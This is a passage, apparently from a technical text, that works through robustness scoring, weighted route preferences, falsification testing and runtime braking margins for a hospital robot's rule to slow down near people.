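| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
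|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| v | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score of the window that starts here | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | – |

In the window from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, the best distance margin is −0.4 and the final speed margin is 0.1, so the window and this part of the run both score 0.1. If the robot were still moving at 0.5 metres per second at 2.0 seconds, the window would score −0.2 and the run would fail. A metre counts the same as a metre per second in the score, which is harmless here because the safety test uses only the score's sign.

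The slow-down rule stays unweighted, as a hard constraint. Weights apply to preferences, such as keeping 3 metres from people where possible and reaching the dock within the minute. Suppose two routes both obey the slow-down rule. The short one passes a person at 1.4 metres and docks with a margin of 0.3. The long one keeps 2.8 metres from people but ends 2 metres short of the dock.

| Weights (room, deadline) | Short route | Long route |
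|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 3, 1 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

These scores use normalised weights. The planner takes the short route with equal weights and the long one with a weight of 3 on room. The staff can look at both routes and say which they prefer.

To test the trained policy, the engineer searches over the person's starting point, speed and changes of direction, the robot's load, the grip of the floor and the detector's delays and misses. The score uses the true distance. Given the condenser results, the engineer should use random sampling and at least two different search methods. If these find no violations, the engineer can then run 3,000 random trips that resemble the hospital's daily traffic. If there are no violations in those trips either, the violation rate would be below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

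On the wards, the monitor can calculate when the robot must start braking. A robot that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 0.7 seconds to slow from 1 metre per second to 0.3. It must therefore start braking within 0.3 seconds of the person coming within 2 metres. If the detector takes 0.2 seconds to report the person, 0.1 seconds remain for an alarm to trigger braking in time. Limiting the robot to 0.8 metres per second on the wards would increase that margin to 0.3 seconds.
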